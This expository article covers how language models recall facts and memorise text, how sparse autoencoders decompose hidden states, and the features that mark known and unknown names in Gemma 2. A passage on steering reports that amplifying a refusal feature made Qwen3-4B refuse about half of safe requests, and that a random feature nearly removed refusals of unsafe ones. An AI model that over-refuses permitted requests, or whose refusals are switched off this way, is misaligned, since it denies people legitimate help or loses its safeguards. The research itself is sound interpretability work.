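# Sparse Autoencoder Features for Factual Recall and Memorisation in Language Models

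## Factual recall and memorisation inside a transformer

In factual recall, a language model produces an attribute of a named subject, such as the director of a film, using information stored in its weights rather than given in the prompt. In verbatim memorisation, it reproduces a passage from its training data word for word. Both take place inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, and in both cases it is hard to tell which part of the network's activity corresponds to the stored item. To investigate this, researchers have used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the activity as a short list of active "features". In these studies, they assume an older account of recall based on work with models such as GPT-2.

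### The parts of a transformer

The correct continuation of the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" is "Sidney Lumet". A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens here are roughly the prompt's eight words, though some tokenizers split "12" into two digits. The model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 has 48 layers, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model of similar design, has 28. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, which many papers call the residual stream.

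Each layer changes the hidden state only by adding to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update in a form that comes down to

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the hidden state of a token, i the number of the layer, a the output of that layer's attention block and m the output of its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). The hidden state at "Men" after layer 10 is therefore the token's starting vector plus twenty additions, ten from attention and ten from MLPs.

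Information moves between tokens only in attention blocks, each of which consists of several attention heads. At a given position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, multiplies their hidden states by its own matrix, and takes the weighted sum of the results. So a head at "by" can bring over information from "Men", but whatever the model computes about the film at "Men" cannot depend on the question, because "directed by" comes later in the sentence.

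An MLP block processes each position separately, and its hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the hidden state and adds that number times a fixed vector back to the hidden state. This is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a vector that the context switches on or off. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at "by" into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Recall succeeds if the first token of "Sidney Lumet" has the highest probability.

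### How the answer reaches the last token

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which hidden states carry a fact. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes their method, causal tracing, as three runs. In the clean run, the model receives the unaltered prompt, and the researcher records the probability of the right answer. In the corrupted run, noise added to part of the prompt, such as the tokens of "12 Angry Men", lowers that probability. The third run keeps the noise but restores a single hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value in the clean run. If the probability recovers, that hidden state carried information that the answer depends on.

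The results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues then rewrote the weights of one such block, and the model gave a different answer about the subject. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with the success of edits across several versions of the editing task, and found that tracing barely predicts where an edit will work. An edit can succeed in a layer where tracing did not place the fact, so a successful edit is not strong evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

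Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information reaches the last token of a prompt. Using about 1,200 queries that GPT-2 answered correctly, and about as many for GPT-J, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen parts of the prompt over a window of several layers. Blocking the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent when the window was in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which states the relation (such as "directed by"), reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

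To see what information the subject's last token holds by then, they converted its hidden state into vocabulary scores, as if it came from the final layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. Zeroing ten consecutive MLP blocks early in GPT-2 lowered this share by about 88 per cent on average, while zeroing attention blocks in the same way lowered it by less than 30 per cent. So the early MLPs add most of the attributes, in somewhat lower layers than those Meng and colleagues had identified.

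The model extracts the requested attribute mostly through attention. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 queries, the eventual answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention block's update to the last position, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP blocks. On average, the answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state at that point, so the attention heads do more than pass on the most prominent attribute.

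On this account, early layers combine "12", "Angry" and "Men" from the example prompt into the hidden state at "Men". *Fact Finding*, a 2023 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes this step. Early and middle MLPs then add what the weights associate with the film, including its director and perhaps its year, genre and actors. Later attention heads move information about the director from "Men" to "by", where the hidden state already reflects the word "directed".

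This account is a simplification. Geva and colleagues found no extraction by attention in about three queries in ten. For 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2 (39.3 per cent in GPT-J), they found a head whose weights linked the subject to the attribute, so the MLPs are probably not the only place where facts are stored. They also acknowledge that reading a hidden state through the vocabulary is approximate, especially in early layers.

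*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) later found that some attention heads attend mainly to the subject and bring over its attributes, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Others attend mainly to the relation and make a range of fitting answers (directors in general, say) more likely without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both. The right answer scores highest because the separate contributions to it add up.

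Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, replicated the recall circuit on Gemma 2, the family of open Google models they later used for their sparse-autoencoder experiments. They used patching, in which they copied one hidden state or one head's output from a run with a name the model could recall facts about into a run with an unfamiliar name, then measured how far the scores shifted towards the familiar name's answer. In both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter model, early heads merged the name into its last token and later heads carried attributes to the final position, for films, songs, basketball players and cities. Because they patched hidden states and attention heads, the replication tests the role of the MLPs in between only indirectly.

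### Facts and passages

A fact here is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (*12 Angry Men*, director, Sidney Lumet). It doesn't include the wording of the prompt, so a model that recalls the fact should both complete "The director of 12 Angry Men is" and answer "Who directed 12 Angry Men?". Meng and colleagues tested their model edits this way and found that a new association carried over to other phrasings while remaining specific to its subject.

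Verbatim memorisation concerns a particular string. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, treat it as a property of the trained weights, and treat extraction (getting the model to output the passage) as evidence for it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, use the usual kind of test. They count a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, produces the following 32 exactly. If a plot summary of *12 Angry Men* passes, a paraphrase of its opening still may not produce the passage, and one wrong token counts as failure even if the text names the right director. The test is so strict that between 10 and 20 per cent of the sequences that Eichin and colleagues drew from an existing list of memorised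 passages failed when they reran it, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and code.

A single prompt may not be enough to distinguish factual recall from memorisation. If the sentence "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by Sidney Lumet" occurs often enough in the training data, a model could complete it correctly either by recalling the fact or by reproducing a memorised string. Rewording the prompt is the natural way to separate the two.

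Memorised passages also differ in how often they appear in the training data. Using a taxonomy from Prashanth and colleagues, Eichin and colleagues call it "recitation" when a memorised passage appears more than five times, and "recollection" when it appears five times or fewer. They set aside sequences with repeating parts, which a model can continue from the pattern alone. Recitation is more common. Repetition would understandably help a model memorise a passage, but it is unclear why some passages need so little of it.

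Eichin and colleagues base their explanation on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and saved checkpoints. For each passage, they compared the direction in weight space that would make the model predict the passage better with the direction in which training on the passage moves the weights. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the two was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, around 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for passages that the model did not memorise. Memorised passages therefore gain more from each exposure. Training on the rest of the data tended to undo the learning of recited passages, which therefore needed repeating, but had little effect on recollected ones. Lower layers were the most involved in both learning and forgetting. The explanation is plausible rather than established, because the study used only 32 passages of each kind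 and simulated the updates at saved checkpoints instead of following the original training steps.

### Why single neurons are poor units for facts

If MLPs supply most of the attributes, individual MLP neurons might store particular facts. Damai Dai and colleagues pursued this idea in 2022 and used the term "knowledge neurons" for the neurons they thought stored factual information.

The simplest account, that a model stores each fact in its own neuron, is hard to believe given the number of facts and neurons. Ferrando and colleagues collected 34,734 players, films, cities and songs, with three to six kinds of attribute for each type, which allows for up to about 153,000 facts. A model need not know them all, but they cover only four types of entity. Going by figures in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest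 about 1.3 million, and these must also handle grammar, code and everything else the model does.

Neurons also appeared to mix subjects. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In the best-known case, a neuron in a vision network fired for both cats' faces and car fronts. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions exactly at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so, and these interfere little if only a few of the concepts occur at once. Each concept is then spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worked from this view and trained a sparse autoencoder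 to recover such directions from a one-layer transformer.

Several researchers disputed that picture in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the classic examples of superposition were misreadings. Based on preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. On this view, most of the seemingly arbitrary mixtures arise when a neuron extends its original job to related ones, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

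This may be of limited help to someone looking for a fact. With the same 2.9 per cent allowance, inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons a model must keep on each token grows with its size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. These numbers are only suggestive, because the neurons serve the whole prediction and not one fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give more direct evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They switched neurons off and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, although the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. They also describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's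 output is easy to interpret, but it isn't specific to either fact. The case against single neurons as units for facts therefore holds even if the critics are right about polysemanticity, because it can rest on how widely a model distributes each fact.

Hidden states are also hard to divide into meaningful parts. Arora and colleagues point out that MLP neuron activations have natural axes, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but the outputs that MLPs add to the hidden state do not. In their tests on subject-verb agreement, circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of MLP outputs. A film's attributes accumulate in the hidden state at "Men", so even if we fully understood the neurons, we would still need a way to divide that vector, such as a sparse autoencoder.

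## How a sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses an encoder to convert a hidden state into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder to convert the list back into an approximation of the hidden state. Each number is how strongly one feature is active. In Gemma 2 2B, the hidden state at "Men" in "12 Angry Men" has 2,304 coordinates. If 50 active features out of 16,000 are enough to approximate it, a researcher can describe it by those 50 instead.

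Training an SAE leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers run the model on billions of tokens, save its hidden states at one layer, and fit the SAE's encoder and decoder to those states.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, x is a hidden state, written as a row of d numbers. The encoder computes

a(x) = JumpReLU(xW_enc + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with d rows and n columns, where n is the number of features in the dictionary. Each column is the encoder direction of one feature, and its dot product with x measures how far x points in that direction. Adding the feature's bias, from the vector b_enc, gives its pre-activation, z. JumpReLU keeps z if it exceeds a threshold θ, learned separately for each feature, and otherwise replaces it with zero. The resulting n numbers are the activations, a(x).

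The decoder then computes the rebuilt state

x̂ = a(x)W_dec + b_dec

W_dec has n rows and d columns, and each row is the decoder direction of one feature. The rebuilt state is therefore a constant vector, b_dec, plus the decoder directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's activation. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) kept every decoder direction at length 1, so an activation of 2 means the feature contributes a vector of length 2.

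Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to reduce the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of x and x̂. In the second term, ‖a(x)‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one. A higher λ gives fewer active features and less accurate rebuilt states. The loss has no term for facts, names or the model's answers, so if a feature for familiar names appears, it is because its direction helps to rebuild hidden states with few active features.

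### A worked example

Take a hidden state with only two coordinates, x = (2, 0.3), and a dictionary of three features. Their encoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), their biases are 0, 0 and −1, and each has a threshold of 0.5. The pre-activations are

z₁ = 2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0 = 2

z₂ = 2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0 = 0.3

z₃ = 2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.44

Only the first value exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so a(x) = (2, 0, 0). If the decoder directions match the encoder directions and b_dec is zero, the rebuilt state is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. With λ = 0.1 and one active feature, the loss is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19.

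The rebuilt state has lost the 0.3 in the second coordinate, although the dictionary contains exactly the right direction for it. Lowering the second feature's threshold would restore it and reduce the error to zero, but at this λ the loss with two active features would be 0.2, slightly higher than with one. Including the weak component lowers the loss only when λ is below 0.09. A feature list could omit a film's less prominent attributes in the same way, even if the model can recall them.

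### Two ways to force sparsity

Early SAEs, including that of Bricken and colleagues, used a plain ReLU, which zeroes only negative values. In the example, a ReLU would let all three features fire and give a worse fit, with a rebuilt state of (2.264, 0.652) and a squared error of about 0.19. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that a pre-activation is often slightly positive even when the feature's concept is absent. Lowering the bias removes these false positives but also lowers every genuine activation, whereas a threshold removes them without changing the larger values. The older loss also pushed all activations towards zero, because it penalised their sum instead of their number.

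Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually has no effect on which features fire for a given input, so the gradient is usually zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimated how moving a threshold changes the average loss, using inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around it. Raising the threshold removes a penalty of λ for each activation that drops out but usually makes the rebuilt state less accurate, and training moves the threshold until these two effects balance.

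*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Since k fixes the number of active features, the main training loss is just the squared error, and researchers can choose the sparsity directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. With k = 1, the worked example gives the same result as before.

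The drawback of TopK is that a feature's activation also depends on the other features. With k = 2, the third feature in the example would fire at 0.44, but it would be zero if a fourth feature had a pre-activation of 0.5. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training with TopK and then replacing it with a fixed threshold, chosen so that k features fire on average. This matters for anyone counting how often a feature fires on familiar names, because a zero under TopK may only mean that other features were stronger, whereas a zero under a threshold means that the pre-activation was low.

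The choice between JumpReLU and TopK seems to make little difference to how interpretable features are. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU rebuilt states at least as accurately as TopK at the same sparsity, and human raters judged randomly chosen features of both kinds about equally interpretable.

### Where an SAE attaches, and how large it is

An SAE can attach to the hidden state after a layer, or to the output of the layer's attention or MLP block. An SAE on the hidden state describes everything that has accumulated at a token so far, while one on an MLP output describes only what that block adds. For recall, the hidden state at the entity token is a natural choice, because attributes accumulate there over several layers. A related tool, the transcoder, takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features approximate a step of computation. Cross-layer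 transcoders, which Anthropic used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, do this for many layers together.

An imperfectly rebuilt vector harms the model's predictions more at some sites than at others. Lieberum and colleagues replaced real vectors in Gemma 2 with rebuilt ones and found that prediction loss rose most for hidden states. They suggest this is because later layers receive everything computed earlier through the hidden state, whereas one attention or MLP block adds only a small part of it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Gemma 3. The pattern may not be universal, since *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results on Qwen3-1.7B for attention outputs.

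Larger dictionaries rebuild hidden states more accurately with the same number of active features, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Some of the additional features result from feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a large dictionary. For example, a feature for film titles might split into features for war films, comedies and so on. Lieberum and colleagues think the sparsity penalty may encourage this, because activating one feature for a common combination incurs a smaller penalty than activating two for its parts. Researchers who find one feature for familiar names in a dictionary of 16,000 features might find several partial ones in a dictionary of a million.

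Some features in the dictionary may also be dead, meaning that they have stopped firing altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features were dead when they took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, the share fell to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 12 million features in the largest were alive. Anthropic still described the features found as a small subset of the model's concepts, and estimated that finding them all by the same method would take far more computation than training the model had. Failing to find a feature for a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one, particularly as two training runs can produce different dictionaries.

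### The public suites

Few research groups have the computing resources to train SAEs for every layer of a model. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training computation and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Most work on recall therefore relies on a handful of public collections. These include Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and its successor, and two collections from 2026 for Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* mostly covers base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. He, Wang and colleagues cover the chat versions, but had not yet released the weights when their paper appeared.

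| Suite | Source | Models | Attached to | Features per SAE | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Hidden state, attention, MLP (27B: hidden state) | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Hidden state, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden state, attention, MLP | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK in training, then a threshold |
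| Qwen-Scope | *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Hidden state | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, with k = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B; nine layers of 8B | Hidden state, attention, MLP (8B: hidden state) | 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU |

Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must give a usable reconstruction without the rest. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), says the technique finds more useful concepts and corrects some flaws in the first Gemma Scope suite.

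Researchers often find a feature with an SAE trained on a base model and then test it in the chat model, which has learned to decline questions. To check whether this is reasonable, Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on each model to rebuild hidden states from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base-model SAEs raised the prediction loss only slightly more than the chat-model SAEs did. They matched the hidden states less closely, perhaps because chat training adds some features that have little effect on the next token. A feature involved in declining to answer could plausibly be one of these, so a base-model SAE may lack it even if the SAE works well on the chat model on average.

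### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and have a person or a language model summarise what they share. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts SAEs with such examples and automatic explanations. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses the site's features for six models. Some features are easy to label, such as one in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek and other languages, and on a picture of it.

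Labels of this kind tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" covers all of its strongest examples and scores well on a common automatic test, although the feature does not fire on most uses of the word. McDougall and colleagues score a label by giving it to a language model with a mixture of passages and asking the model to pick those on which the feature fires. This method would expose the bad label only if the mixture contained other uses of "stop". Similarly, a label such as "famous people" needs testing on obscure people, famous places and common words.

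A second kind of label comes from a feature's effect on output tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) converts the feature's decoder direction into vocabulary scores, much as Geva and colleagues did with hidden states. The highest-scoring tokens are those the feature directly promotes. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, they include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled".

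The method works for only some features. By Liu and Deng's criteria, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models have a coherent set of output tokens, with the highest shares in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost nothing in the early layers to more than half in the last. The method is therefore less likely to work for middle-layer features at an entity token. These features may act mainly by changing what later attention heads attend to, which a list of output tokens cannot show.

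### Searching for recall features

Researchers usually search for features by comparing activations on contrasting prompts rather than reading through thousands of labels. To find a feature that marks known names, for example, they choose two sets of prompts that differ in whether the name is known and as little as possible otherwise, such as "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men" and the same sentence with the invented title "20 Angry Men". They run the model on both sets and record every feature's activation at a fixed token. Ferrando and colleagues use the entity token, where the model has processed the whole name but not any question that follows it. At the last token of a question, the activations would mix information about the name with information about the relation being asked about.

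The next step is to rank the features. Ferrando and colleagues compare how often each feature fires on the two sets, which gives the separation scores in their results on Gemma 2. *Qwen-Scope* describes ranking them by the difference in mean activation. The two rankings can disagree. For example, a feature that fires very strongly on 5 per cent of known names and never on unknown ones may have a large difference in means, but it would miss the other 95 per cent of known names.

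Some high-ranking features may respond to something common that happens to differ between the sets. To exclude these, Ferrando and colleagues drop any feature that fires on more than 2 per cent of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Finally, they repeat the measurement on names they did not use in the search. They use half of their names to find features, 10 per cent to choose settings such as steering strength, and 40 per cent for testing.

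The search needs held-out names because it covers about 426,000 features (16,384 in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers), and some of them would separate a small set of names by luck. However, held-out names cannot correct a bias that is also present in the names used for the search. If the known names in both sets are shorter than the unknown ones, or contain more common words, a feature that tracks that difference will pass the test too.

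He, Wang and colleagues used a different method to find a feature for refusing harmful requests. They started from one harmful request and a written refusal, kept the features that were active on at least five tokens of the refusal, and chose the one that worked best for steering. This method needs very little data, but it selects a feature for its effect when amplified and doesn't show when the feature fires on ordinary text.

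### Reading information out: probes and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states, for example to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. If it does well on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the label in a form that a simple function can extract. The model itself may make no use of that information. Gao and colleagues used very small probes, each with a single feature as input. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language, they fitted

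p = σ(wz + b)

where z is the feature's pre-activation, w and b are two fitted numbers, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the predicted probability of "yes". They kept the best feature for each task. It did better than the best single coordinate of the hidden state, so the dictionary had made these properties easier to find without any labels in training. A probe on the whole hidden state is a harder comparison, because it can combine thousands of coordinates.

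Studies often summarise a probe or a feature by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a feature has activations of 5, 3 and 1 on three known names, and 2 and 0 on two unknown names. The known name scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

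Ties affect the AUROC of SAE features because most activations are zero. A feature that fires on half of the known names and no unknown ones has an AUROC of only 0.75, even though every name it fires on is known. AUROC also depends on which examples are used. A feature can separate film stars from invented names almost perfectly but be little use for telling which minor actors the model knows.

### Changing features: ablation, steering and patching

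To find out whether a feature affects the model's output, researchers have to change the feature. In ablation, they set its activation to zero and measure how the output changes. If the model usually names the right director but stops doing so after ablation, the answer depended on the feature, at least for that prompt. Ablation can only test prompts on which the feature fires, and if ablating a feature has no effect, other features may carry the same information.

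A good control is to remove another feature of similar size. Liu and Deng did this for features with coherent output tokens in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the prompts where each feature fired most strongly. Removing the chosen feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the control did in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

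In steering, researchers add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the hidden state:

x_new = x + αd

where d is the decoder direction and α the strength. A negative α suppresses the feature. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic took such results to mean that features shape the model's behaviour and do not merely accompany certain inputs. They do show that the direction can cause the behaviour. Whether the feature has that role at the strengths it reaches in ordinary text is a further question, because α can take it far outside its natural range.

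Strong steering can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the feature's meaning. He, Wang and colleagues steered the chat version of Qwen3-4B towards refusal on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests. Steering with the chosen feature raised refusals of unsafe requests from 68.5 to 95 per cent, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 3 to 52 per cent. Steering with a random feature cut refusals of unsafe requests to 2.3 per cent, so someone who had tried only that feature might have concluded that it suppresses refusal. As they increased α, the chosen feature's effect on unsafe requests peaked and then fell to almost nothing.

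Patching, which copies a value from one run into another, also works on a single feature. A researcher might run the model on "12 Angry Men", record a feature's activation at "Men", and substitute it for the same feature's activation at "Men" in a run on "20 Angry Men". If the model becomes more likely to name a director, the feature carries part of the difference between the two titles. Patching has an advantage over steering with an arbitrary α because the value comes from a real run, although its combination with the rest of the second run may be unusual. The result also depends on the pair of prompts, since patching cannot reveal anything that both runs have in common.

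### The part that the SAE fails to rebuild

Ablation has a further complication, because an SAE never rebuilds the hidden state exactly. The reconstruction error is

e = x − x̂

which in the worked example is (2, 0.3) − (2, 0) = (0, 0.3). Suppose a researcher wants to ablate the first feature. One way is to set its activation to zero, run the decoder and put the result into the model. The new state is (0, 0), which lacks both the feature and the 0.3 that the SAE had already missed. If the model then gets a fact wrong, either loss could be responsible. The proper comparison is with a run that uses the rebuilt state (2, 0) without any ablation.

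The other way to ablate the feature is to subtract its contribution, 2 × (1, 0), from the original state, which gives (0, 0.3) and leaves the error in place. Liu and Deng describe their ablations as a single subtraction from the hidden state. This is usually better, because removing the error can do a lot of damage on its own.

How much damage depends on how one measures it. A common measure is the share of loss recovered, which *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) defines as

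(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

Here L_clean is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden state, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace it. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million features scored 98.2 per cent on GPT-4. They considered this score misleading, because zeroing the hidden state damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By the measure they preferred, GPT-4 with reconstructed states predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation. GPT-4 may well lose rare facts when its states are reconstructed, but a loss averaged over ordinary text cannot confirm this.

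Even when the error is kept in place, it may contain some of the information that the researcher meant to remove. If the SAE had given the first feature an activation of 1.6 instead of 2, subtracting it would leave 0.4 of the original component for later layers to use. The dictionary may also lack whole features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the hidden state can predict part of the error, and less of it in larger SAEs. It suggests that this is because much of the error consists of ordinary linear features that the SAE has not learned. So if a model still names Sidney Lumet after a researcher has ablated every feature that seems to concern the film, the information about the director may be in features that the search missed or in the error.

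McDougall and colleagues try to reduce the problem by fine-tuning some of their SAEs, after normal training, with an extra loss term that penalises differences between the model's predictions from the original and the rebuilt states. This should favour features that affect the output over those that just account for a large part of the hidden state. The extra term still averages over all kinds of text, so a study of recall would need to check separately whether the model can answer the study's factual questions from the rebuilt states.

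## Features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2

When asked about a person or film it has no information on, a chat model may say that it doesn't know, or it may invent an answer. Most research on recall had dealt with facts that models get right, so it was unclear why a model does one or the other. Ferrando and colleagues suspected that the model detects whether it can recall facts about a name. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, they found one feature that fires mostly on known names and another that fires mostly on unknown ones. Steering with the second made the chat model decline nearly every question they tried. Other researchers have since built an unlearning method on these features and checked whether the model uses them.

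### Sorting names into known and unknown

The names belong to 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Ferrando and colleagues collected each player's birthplace, birth date and teams; each film's director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast; each city's country, population, elevation and coordinates; and each song's artist, album, year and genre. For each attribute, they gave the base model an incomplete sentence, such as "The place of birth of the player Michael Jordan is", and compared its completion with Wikidata using fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling.

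Ferrando and colleagues labelled a name known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped names with exactly one right answer. The labels depend on each model's answers, so a city can be labelled known for Gemma 2 9B and unknown for Gemma 2 2B.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some labels will be wrong. A model may correctly guess attributes of a name it has learned nothing about, or may have learned a lot about a name but not the attributes in the test. They wanted only a reasonable division of the names.

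Guessing probably affects some types of name more than others. The sound of a city's name often reveals its country, and a song's title may suggest its genre, but an exact birth date is very hard to guess. Names with more attributes are also more likely to be counted as known by chance. Suppose a model knows nothing about the names but guesses each attribute correctly one time in five, independently. It would get two or more right, enough for a name to count as known, for about 10 per cent of players, who have three attributes each, and about 34 per cent of films, which have six.

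Random errors of this kind blur the difference between the two groups, so they should make a good feature look worse than it is. Dropping the names with one right answer should make a feature look better than it is. These names often fall between known and unknown, and a feature could separate the two extremes well without being much use for the names in between.

### Choosing one feature for four types of name

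Ferrando and colleagues gave every feature a separation score, based on its activations at the entity token:

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

Here f_known is the share of known names on which the feature fires at all, and f_unknown is the corresponding share for unknown names. A feature that fires on 70 per cent of known players and 10 per cent of unknown ones has a score of 0.60 for players. For features that detect unknown names, the score is f_unknown minus f_known. Weak and strong activations count equally.

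They wanted features that respond to recognition in general rather than to, say, famous basketball players. To find them, they calculated the score separately for each type of name, took each feature's lowest score, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest:

known-name feature = the feature with the largest value of min(s_players, s_films, s_cities, s_songs)

Suppose there are two types, players and songs. Feature A scores 0.80 on players and 0.50 on songs, while feature B scores 0.60 and 0.55. The rule selects B because its lowest score is 0.55 and A's is 0.50, even though A has the higher average (0.65 against 0.575). A feature that fires only on famous players would score close to zero on songs, so the rule would not select it. The search covered all layers at once and left out features that fire too often on ordinary text.

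The feature this rule selects may not be the best detector for any single type. If the only goal is to test whether a model recognises a film, a film-specific feature that the rule does not select may work better.

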